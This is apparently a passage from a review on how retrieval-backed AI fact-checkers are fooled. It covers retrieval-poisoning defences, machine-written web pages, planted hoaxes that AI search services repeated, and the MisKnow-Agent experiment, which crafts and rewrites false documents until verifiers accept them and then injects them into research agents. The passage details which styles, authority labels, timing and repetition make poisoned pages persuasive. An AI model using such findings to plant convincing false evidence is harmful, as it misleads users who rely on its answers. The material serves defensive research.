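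The second part looks at vocabulary. GLAD represents each sentence by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that few other sentences contain, and sorts the sentences into three groups. It takes the largest group to be the genuine evidence. A sentence is more suspicious if its words are far from the centre of that group, or if its own group is small:

lexical suspicion(*i*) = 0.6 × distance from the centre of the largest group + 0.4 × (1 − size of own group ÷ *k*)

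GLAD then rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within the set and averages them.

Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five misleading sentences for each claim in the training data of two fact-checking datasets. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences that the search retrieved. It always discards half of the retrieved sentences, so random selection would have removed about 50%. Using coherence alone removed 57% to 78%. Using vocabulary alone removed only 17% to 27%, well below chance, so it mostly threw out genuine evidence. Vocabulary helped only when combined with coherence.

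The planted sentences cut the verifier's score on the harder dataset by about half, and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of that loss. Without planted sentences, GLAD made almost no difference to the score.

However, Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence used to train the verifier, and tested it with evidence from a clean collection. Their results show that GLAD can limit the damage from training a verifier on bad evidence, but not how well it protects a verifier that is given false pages while checking a claim, as happens with a popular myth.

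The conditions also favoured the filter. The attack planted five sentences per claim and the system retrieved 20, so the planted ones would usually be in the minority. One model generated all the planted sentences, they were not tailored to the defence, and the verifier was a small classifier instead of a large language model. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge these last three limits and say the most pressing next step is to test GLAD against an attacker who knows about it.

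### When the myth is in the majority

As an invented example, suppose that a search for a popular myth returns ten passages, of which seven repeat the myth and three correct it. Passages in the same camp have a similarity of 0.9, and passages in opposite camps have a similarity of 0.6. Each passage is compared with the nine others:

coherence of a myth passage = (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) ÷ 9 = 0.80

coherence of a correct passage = (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.6) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67

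The correct passages look more suspicious, so a coherence filter removes them first. If it discards half the set, as GLAD does, it removes all three corrections and two myth passages. The vocabulary score would probably also count against the corrections, because the seven myth passages are likely to form the largest group.

This can change the verdict on a false claim from inconclusive to supported. Under VeriScore's rule, the original ten passages make the claim inconclusive because they disagree. The five left after filtering all state the myth, so the claim is marked supported.

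The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If *m* of *N* passages state the myth, with similarity *a* within each camp and *b* between them, then

coherence of myth − coherence of truth = (2*m* − *N*)(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*N* − 1)

As long as passages resemble their own camp more than the other, the larger camp has the higher coherence, whichever camp is right.

Real passages are harder to separate, because embeddings reflect a passage's topic as well as its position, and an article that debunks a myth usually repeats the myth's words. Similarity may then barely differ between the two sides, and the filter would remove passages more or less at random. Corrections could also resemble one another more closely than the many versions of a myth do, which would help keep them from being removed. Qazi and colleagues did not test popular misconceptions, so it is unknown how often the failure occurs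 in practice.

Other ways of measuring agreement have the same weakness. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG, which uses a language model to find contradictions between passages and then looks for a large set of passages that don't contradict each other. In the example, the largest such set is the seven passages that state the myth.

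RobustRAG's majority vote would also choose the myth, by seven to three. Its keyword version might do better. With ten usable answers and the default settings, it keeps any keyword that occurs in at least two of them, so keywords from both groups of answers would remain. The model would then have to choose between them without seeing the passages or the counts, so it would have to rely on what it learned in training.

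Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, starts from nearly the opposite idea to GLAD's. Passages that an attacker produces together tend to be unusually alike, so TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and treats a cluster as suspect if its passages are too similar. (Qazi and colleagues' comparison may not be a fair test of TrustRAG, because they describe it as removing the smaller cluster, which differs from Zhou and colleagues' account.) This method could help against copied errors, but it could also remove a correction that ten news sites had reprinted from one health agency. In the invented example, the passages within each camp are equally similar, so similarity gives no reason to prefer either camp.

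In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes out what it learned about the question in training, compares this with the remaining passages and chooses which information to use. With both stages, the model answered 82% to 85% of the questions correctly in the test where RobustRAG fell to 15%, whatever the share of planted passages. When every passage was planted, it scored 83%, and those correct answers can only have come from what the model learned in training.

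That memory is a good defence against a false answer that an attacker has just made up, because the model has never seen that answer. But Zhou and colleagues describe the memory as reflecting "the consensus from extensive pre-training" (the model's first training, on a large body of text), so for a popular misconception the memory may be just one more copy of the error.

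## When the evidence was written by a language model

A language model's errors can enter a verdict through the search results as well as through the judging model's memory. Language models now write many of the pages that a search returns, and those pages can contain errors that the models learned in training or made up while writing.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Recent estimates run from a tenth of all pages to about half of new articles, partly because researchers count different things.

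Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train language models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

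Visokay and colleagues ran a detector, a program that looks for patterns typical of model-written text, on every page, and a second detector on pages with English text. To correct the raw counts for detector errors, they measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, when language models wrote almost none of the web, and misses on collections of text whose origin they knew. The correction for misses is weaker, because much of the test text came from 2023 models and newer models may be harder to detect. The estimate also leaves out pages behind logins and pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, so it doesn't cover most social media.

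Machine-written text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. Its share was 33% for English pages and 17% for pages without English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites. It was 27.5% on the least-linked 90% of sites and 11.6% on the most heavily linked. A verifier checking an obscure claim may find only little-known sites, so it may retrieve more machine-written pages than the average suggests. Using an AI search tool could have the same effect. TechSpot's *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* describes a 2025 study in which these tools drew on less prominent sites than those in Google's top links.

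Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but found signs of machine writing on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. They reported the raw share of flagged pages, a practice Visokay and colleagues criticise because that share includes the detector's errors. Those errors don't seem large enough to explain the gap. If the detector finds 72% of machine-written pages, as it did on one test collection, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a flagged share of 10% means a true share of about 13%, still far below 33%. The remaining gap may come from differences in which pages each team counted, how much of each page it gave to the detector, and what score it required to flag a page.

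Old pages also lower these averages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and that these are not a random sample.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35% for websites new in mid-2025. They used the Internet Archive and a commercial detector, and judged each page by its longest paragraph. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) cites a higher figure from the company Graphite, whose study suggested that AI now writes as many online articles as people do.

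### What reaches search results

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured how often Bing returns machine-written sites. In 2025, the researchers searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles from wikiHow and examined 15 pages from each site in the results. They called a site machine-written if a language model appeared to have written most or all of its text.

By this test, 13.6% of the sites were machine-written. For 44% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site. He and Govindan treat these figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from the newest models. However, they could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites because the others did not yield 15 usable pages. How-to questions may also attract more machine-written sites than other searches do.

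In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked at the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged about 16% of those pages. All the questions were in English and relevant to the United States, and the result depends on a single detector.

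Some search systems may even rank machine-written text above human writing. He and Govindan cite earlier research that found this in neural retrievers, which compare the meanings of texts through embeddings, but not in systems that match words. In their own Bing data, machine-written sites had no such advantage and ranked only slightly below other sites, with a median rank of 12 versus 11.

### The Retrieval Collapse experiment

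These surveys describe the web at one moment. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to search results as the share of machine-written pages grows. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard test collection for search engines, and downloaded ten Google results for each. They then had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write two sets of synthetic pages:

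- **Content-farm pages:** the model merged a random selection of the Google results into a new article, and worked in distinctive keywords from them to attract search engines.
- **Misleading pages:** the model wrote an attention-grabbing article without seeing the Google results, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues tested each set separately. For each question, they started with ten Google results and added one synthetic page in each of 20 rounds, so 20 of the final 30 pages were synthetic. One of two rankers chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The first ranker was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, with more weight for rare words. The second was GPT-5-nano itself. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether pages and answers agreed with the known answer.

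The table shows what share of the top ten was synthetic.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Content-farm pages, BM25 | Content-farm pages, model-based ranker | Misleading pages, BM25 | Misleading pages, model-based ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 24.3% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 0.09% |

A random ranker would give content-farm pages the same share of the top ten as they have of the whole pool. Both rankers gave them a larger share, about 80% by the end. (According to the paper's text, the model-based ranker's share stayed above BM25's, but in the paper's table it is slightly lower in the last round.) Answer accuracy changed little, from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the model-based ranker.

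BM25 returned far fewer misleading pages, and the model-based ranker returned almost none. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The answering model also rarely cited the misleading pages it received. In the last round, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten but only 0.5% of the citations.

This result seems encouraging for verifiers that use a language model to rank pages, but the ranker may have rejected the misleading pages because they fitted the question poorly, not because they were false. The content-farm pages contained material and keywords from Google's top results, and the misleading pages did not. A popular misconception usually fits the question very well, so the ranker might not reject a page that repeats one.

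Accuracy held up in the first test because the content-farm pages were mostly good. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the Google results and 38.4% of the misleading pages. Machine-written pages are therefore not necessarily false. Nor are the Google results that weren't judged correct, since some may just not have answered the question. An article that merges several pages has more chances to include the answer.

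Merging can spread errors in the same way. Suppose one of the ten Google results states a falsehood, and each of the 20 content-farm pages merges three of the ten. On average, six of the new pages will draw on the false one (20 × 3 ÷ 10). If they all keep the false statement, it appears on seven pages out of 30 instead of one out of ten. All seven depend on one source, though the wording differs on each. Yu and colleagues did not trace statements from page to page, so their results don't show how often a model keeps such an error.

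Evidence from the real web suggests that machine-written pages often share an origin. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning between machine-written websites was 33% higher than between other sites. Eighteen machine-written sites identified by He and Govindan, with more than 290,000 posts in total on subjects such as recipes and home life, all sent their advertising income to the same account. If a verifier found a claim on several of these sites, the claim would appear to come from several publishers.

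Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their findings on the live web, and that their content-farm pages used only generic optimisation. They also measured answers to ordinary search questions, not verdicts on misconceptions.

### Invented facts on a handful of pages

A single web page can be enough to get a false statement into an AI answer. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote an article on his own website ranking tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. At that point, the only source was his article, on a site with little traffic.

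Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article ranking herself first, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that his BBC article about the hoax and a few blog posts had already repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim more prominent by mentioning it.

Satire can have the same effect by accident. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

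Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the effect more systematically. They invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted articles about it on public platforms that AI search services often cite. Within seven days, 8 of 10 services cited the articles. The articles also contained distinctive names, phrases and numbers, which in the strongest case appeared in 65.7% of later answers. In a separate trial, they paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited one of them within an hour.

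The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a platform that a service already favoured outweighed more than 20 matching posts on less favoured ones. None of 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site was cited within a week, so Germain's success with a personal website may not be typical. These comparisons used topics with little competing material, so the findings apply better to data voids than to famous myths, which many other pages discuss. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can reliably change arbitrary answers.

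The invented skin condition bixonimania, described in the previous section, is harder to interpret. Almira Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she created it to show students how material from Common Crawl ends up in language models. She put obvious warnings in the fake papers, including a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser" and a statement in the methods section that the entire paper is made up.

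When she described her symptoms to chatbots, they suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more likely causes such as allergies. She says they treated the condition as better established once a peer-reviewed paper had cited it. The journal, *Cureus*, later retracted that paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. We know which pages introduced the condition, but we can't tell from her account what the chatbots learned in training and what they found by searching, so the case is weaker evidence about retrieval than Germain's.

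A false AI answer doesn't always come from a false page. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported one AI error in June 2026. To tell whether a false page caused an error like this, an investigator needs a record of the pages the system retrieved.

### How a model's error can return as evidence

The incidents above began with people who invented something. A language model's own mistake could follow the same route. Take the example from the first section of a travel page that credits a town with a museum it has never had:

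1. A language model writes the page and invents the museum.
2. Someone publishes the page without checking it.
3. A search engine adds the page to its index.
4. The same model, or another one, later mentions the museum in an answer.
5. A verifier searches for the museum, finds the travel page and marks the claim as supported.

People seldom write about museums that don't exist, so contradicting pages are unlikely. Under VeriScore's rule, one page that states the claim is then enough for it to count as supported.

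The loop closes only if the later answer contains the same mistake as the page. Suppose that a model makes a certain false claim with probability *q* whenever it writes about a subject, and that people have published *k* pages on the subject that the model wrote separately. Then

P(at least one page states the false claim) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If a model makes a particular mistake 2% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten pages it writes will contain it. At 30%, the chance is 97%. These figures are invented, and the search would still have to find a page with the mistake. But they suggest that a verifier would still catch most one-off inventions while increasingly confirming the errors a model makes often. Different models may also tend to make the same errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

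The false page may also enter the judging model's training data. The model's memory would then match the evidence set, so a defence that compares the two, as TrustRAG does, might not detect the error.

Liu and colleagues measured the path from publication to citation, and Yu and colleagues measured how synthetic pages rise in search results. Neither team followed a model's spontaneous error from publication to a fact-checker's verdict, so it is still uncertain how often the whole loop occurs.

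### Filtering out machine-written pages

One possible defence is to run an AI-text detector on the search results and discard the pages it flags. How well this works depends heavily on the detector and on the age of the model that wrote the text.

He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. They combined its scores for 15 pages from each site. This method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. But when they created 67 sites with Wix's AI website builder in September 2026, it missed every one. It also missed all the test sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models.

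Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites. It also correctly classified 1,320 individual pages, half from the Wix sites and half from 2014. Visokay and colleagues found that a recent version of the detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, though it missed 29% of machine-written text in languages other than English.

He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with the commercial detector would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. At 15 pages per site, the commercial detector would cost about seven cents a page. Screening ten search results for one claim would cost around 70 cents, more than the 49 cents that Zhao and colleagues reported for checking a whole answer with SAFE. A developer could reduce the cost by storing the scores of pages that come up often.

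Pangram also offers a free detector, which is less reliable. Visokay and colleagues set it to flag 1% of human-written text in benchmark tests, but on pages from before 2022 it wrongly flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. About 20% of such bilingual pages are now machine-written. If the detector finds 72% of these and still wrongly flags 28.5% of the rest, then

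share of flagged bilingual pages that are machine-written = (0.20 × 0.72) ÷ (0.20 × 0.72 + 0.80 × 0.285) ≈ 39%

Most of the bilingual pages the filter discarded would therefore be human-written. The detector also needs at least 50 words, so it would not work on the one- or two-line snippets SAFE reads.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor filter for falsehoods, because it wouldn't show whether removing that text would raise or lower the share of correct pages. At the end of Yu and colleagues' experiment, removing all the content-farm pages would have lowered that share from 61.8% to 51.7% in one case, while removing all the misleading pages would have raised it from 42.9% to 51.7% in another.

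Dolezal and colleagues tested whether websites contained more false statements in months when more of the sites were machine-written. They found no significant relationship (the correlation was −0.19, with *p* = 0.27), although 75% of the US adults they surveyed thought they were encountering more false information as AI content spread. With only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

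A perfect detector of machine-written text would still let through falsehoods that people wrote, such as Germain's hot-dog ranking, the "Brazilian aardvark" and the many misconceptions older than language models. If it also flagged text that a model had only edited, it would remove an accurate page by a doctor who had used a model to improve the wording.

Authorship may be more useful for judging whether pages are independent. A verifier that finds five machine-written pages could count them as fewer than five sources without assuming they are wrong, much as Dong and colleagues reduce the votes of likely copiers. To decide how much to reduce the count, a developer would need to know how often different models make the same mistake, which none of these studies measured.

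## How the judging model weighs pages that are wrong

No filter on authorship can remove every false page, so some will reach the judging model. The probability that the model then accepts their claims is P(*A* | *R*), the second factor in the chance of false support. The model can draw on both the evidence set and its memory, but it is usually instructed to judge by the evidence, because its memory is out of date on recent events and may contain the same errors as the answer it is checking. If the pages are wrong and its memory is right, a model that follows this instruction will confirm a falsehood.

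Bayes' rule shows how a careful judge would combine the two:

odds after = odds from memory × likelihood ratio of the evidence

Suppose a model, working from memory, assigns a claim a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9), then reads one moderately reliable page with a likelihood ratio of 2.33, as in the earlier example. The odds rise to 0.26, a probability of 21%, so the model should still rate the claim as probably false. To accept it, the model would have to treat the page as more than nine times as likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a similar system, which attaches a confidence to each fact the model states from memory and uses an explicit number for how much weight to give the evidence. Ordinary judging models have no such setting, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much weight those models give a page.

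### Memory against evidence

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, then gave them a document with the answer changed. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

These models are now old, but the experiment also identified conditions that affect which side wins:

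- **Size of the error:** models resisted errors that were far from the truth. The maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 milligrams. When the document gave 45, GPT-4o repeated it. When the document gave 300, GPT-4o ignored it and answered 20, its own original (and also wrong) answer.
- **Confidence:** for every 10-point rise in the probability that a model gave its own answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often.
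- **Instructions:** GPT-4 followed the document less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment than when the prompt told it to rely strictly on the text.
- **Other documents:** adding four related documents reduced GPT-4o's adoption of the wrong answer from 58% to 38%.

Instructions matter here because a verifier's prompt often resembles the strict version. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that eight models followed a false document 95% to 99% of the time in a compliance test.

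Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which used the answer from memory whenever the model was relatively more confident in it. On questions where either the memory or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But it quadrupled the rate at which GPT-4o wrongly stuck to its memory, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

Newer models still tend to follow a page that is wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, using only questions that all five could answer correctly from memory. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases on every question set except FaithEval, whose false claims are more obviously absurd.

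Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and the open-weight models often identified the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. In realistic writing tasks that required using the documents, the models flagged almost all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. They may therefore fail to flag many common misconceptions, which are popular partly because they sound plausible.

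*MisleadQA* (2026) found a similar weakness in six models. False text on the right topic led them to the wrong answer on 75% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. True text that didn't apply to the question misled them on 29% of the questions, though one model, OLMo-2-13B, accounted for much of this.

Evidence that clearly answers the question can strongly protect a model against a wrong claim. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a wrong hint along with passages that either contained the right answer or were neutral. In one test, the models adopted the hint in 14 of 34 cases when the passages were neutral. When the passages contained the right answer, the models never adopted the hint and answered correctly in 31 of 34 cases. The wrong answer came from a hint rather than a competing page, but the result suggests that one clear correction in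 the evidence can make a large difference.

### Models as fact-checkers

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on giving verdicts on claims, a slightly different task from answering questions. The claims came from PolitiFact, the fact-checking site Snopes and a collection of numerical claims. They first asked each model for its verdict several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if it always gave the same one. They then showed the model accurate evidence if its verdict was wrong, or evidence that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the verdict if it was right.

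The table covers only claims on which the model was confident.

| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

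For most of these models, false evidence overturned correct verdicts more often than accurate evidence overturned wrong ones. Only DeepSeek-v3 clearly did better than that. (Mistral's first figure is based on few claims, because it was confident and correct on only about 5% of them.)

The second column is just as important for misconceptions, because a model that is confident a myth is true may not change its verdict when given a page that corrects it. In this test, accurate evidence failed to correct more than half of each model's confident errors. Sun and colleagues left out cases in which the model's memory and the evidence were both wrong, as they can be with a popular myth.

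Making a judging model more sceptical of false pages may also make it reject accurate news about events after its training. Sun and colleagues also tested true claims about such events, keeping only those that the models got wrong without evidence. Given accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B, the most easily misled model in the table, accepted 97% of these claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26%.

This trade-off may be smaller for larger models. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model was better than the 8-billion-parameter model at both keeping correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones.

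A judging model's memory can also influence its verdict without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), verifiers often kept giving a definite verdict as the researchers removed evidence, when they should have switched to "not enough information". A verdict of "supported" may therefore rest partly on what the model already believed.

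### What makes a wrong page convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to answer using only the text, and recorded which paragraph its answer matched. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer matched it.

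A page's relevance to the question influenced the judging model most. Adding scientific references or rewriting a paragraph in a more objective tone either made no difference to a page's win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line stating which question the page addressed raised the win rate substantially. A page that repeats a myth in the same words as the claim may therefore have an advantage in both the search ranking and the judging.

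More elaborate fabrications can also persuade newer models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 4,800 false claims by distorting news articles, and had one language model draft supporting evidence while others criticised and revised it. Seven models then rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average of 1.94. Evidence revised over three rounds raised this to 3.91. With evidence from an earlier, simpler method, the average was 1.72, so the increase depended on how well the evidence was fabricated.

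The researchers reduced the effect by using a second model to generate warnings for the first about the likely intent behind the evidence. This defence may be less useful against misconceptions, because most people who repeat them aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Models do pay attention to a named source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, such as two different dates of birth for the same person. They measured how much naming the sources changed the model's choice:

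source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. This order was largely consistent across models and is the one many people would choose. All the sources were fictional, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a particular newspaper.

### Repetition by weak sources

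That preference for official sources turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables:** two different users each posted the same table. All the models now preferred the social media answer, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 percentage points.
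- **Two users, one table:** the same two users were named above a single table. The models still preferred the government's answer, and the shift was only 6 points.
- **One user, the same table twice:** the models again preferred the social media answer, with a shift of 30 points, although the second copy added no new source.

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people who vouched for it. The number of people should count for much more than repetition when weighing corroboration. A judging model with this weakness would count nine copies of an error as strong support.

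Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The models had to answer without reasoning, and the two options were equally plausible. A model that reasons about a familiar subject may behave differently. The effect also varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) simulated social media feeds and found that Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements as more true, while GPT-5-nano was slightly sceptical of them.

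A judging model can respond to conflicting evidence by choosing "inconclusive". Schuster and colleagues tested this by adding the option "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, that was the only reasonable choice, but 8 of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. VeriScore's rule that conflicting results make a claim inconclusive therefore works only if the judging model applies it, and many models seem unlikely to.

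### The MisKnow-Agent experiment

The tests described so far gave a model false evidence directly. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when deep research agents find false evidence themselves. These agents plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report.

MisKnow-Agent, a system built for the study, generated a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark. One task was to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a chemistry program called Gaussian 23 has a new command that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. MisKnow-Agent then wrote documents in four styles to support each conclusion, and attributed them to invented institutions with high, medium or low authority. After filtering,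 5,933 documents remained.

Zhu and colleagues inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different language models. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, but supplied the documents as local files because they couldn't alter its search. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, rather than merely mentioning it. A language model made these judgments and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports.

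The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion. The documents were written as academic papers from high-authority institutions, with up to three per task, except where the table varies these conditions.

| Condition | Average of six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No false documents | 0% | not tested |
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents | 61.0% | 54% |
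| High authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Academic paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

A single document misled the open agents more than half the time. Adding more had little effect, with adoption peaking at three documents and falling slightly to 58.3% with five. The repetition tests differed because a second copy had to outweigh a page that disagreed. Here the conclusions were newly invented, so the web probably contained few pages that directly contradicted them.

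Low authority offered only modest protection, except with Gemini. The effect of style is harder to interpret because the papers were also much longer (1,200 to 2,000 words) than the social media posts (120 to 300 words), so they had more room for invented detail. The effect may also depend on the model. When Luo and colleagues made their false documents more formal, Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to carry out the task, while the other models hardly changed.

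The documents' position in the search results barely mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last, so moving a bad page down the list without removing it would help little.

Timing had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during the research, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its final report. When the false evidence came early, later searches could still displace it. The researchers also added the late documents directly to the last search results, whereas the mid-research documents had to match one of the agent's searches, which may explain part of the jump. A simple verifier is closer to the late case, since it gives a verdict immediately after reading its evidence.

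Zhu and colleagues also separated finding a false document from believing it:

share adopting = share retrieving a false document × share adopting after retrieval

The same product, P(*R*) × P(*A* | *R*), applies here to research reports instead of single claims. WebThinker running on the model Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. Across the six configurations, the rate of adoption after retrieval, P(*A* | *R*), ranged from 51% to 81%.

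Bad pages aren't rare in real web searches, even though nobody inserts one into every search. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that 4.3% of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar sites.

### A fact-check that uses the same pages

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second was a fact-check of the finished report, which worked much like a search-backed verifier:

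1. A language model picks out the claims that matter to the report's conclusion.
2. It searches for evidence on each one.
3. It keeps the claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

The fact-checker searched the same collection of pages as the original research, including the false documents. This is realistic because a verifier usually searches the same web that misled the model it is checking.

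| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37% to 57% |
| Fact-check after the research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Of the effects measured, the fact-check is the closest to false support, and its success depended heavily on the model. With Intern-S1-Pro, adoption of false conclusions fell only from 76% to 58%, so about three-quarters remained. In the best case, it fell from 60% or 65% to 20%, so about a third remained. Using both defences helped the other two models further, but with Intern-S1-Pro it was slightly worse than using either one alone. The researchers suggest that the fact-check may have found the false documents again and accepted them.

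These survival rates only approximate how often the fact-check found support for a false conclusion. Some false conclusions may have survived because the fact-check never selected them for checking, and the same language model both wrote and checked each report. A developer could use a different model as the verifier, but it would still find the same pages.

### Verifiers that rejected every document

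One result from the same experiment seems much more encouraging. Five language models with web search each examined all 5,933 false documents one at a time and rejected every one. Three of these models adopted many of the false conclusions when they ran the research agents.

But Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if all five models had rejected it. If any model accepted a document, MisKnow-Agent rewrote it and submitted it again, and dropped it if any model still accepted it after a set number of attempts. The perfect score therefore results from how they selected the documents, and can't show that verifiers are robust.

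The models also had an easier task than the research agents. They searched the ordinary web, which did not contain the false documents, and they were instructed to reject any claim they found no support for. This made it easy to reject claims such as an invented command in a chemistry program. With three labels, many of these rejections might have been "inconclusive" instead of "contradicted".

A popular misconception would probably have been more likely to get past a verifier, because a search for it finds real pages that repeat it. If the verifier had accepted the document, MisKnow-Agent would have rewritten it until the claim no longer had such support. The selection therefore tended to remove the falsehoods that a search-backed verifier is most likely to confirm.

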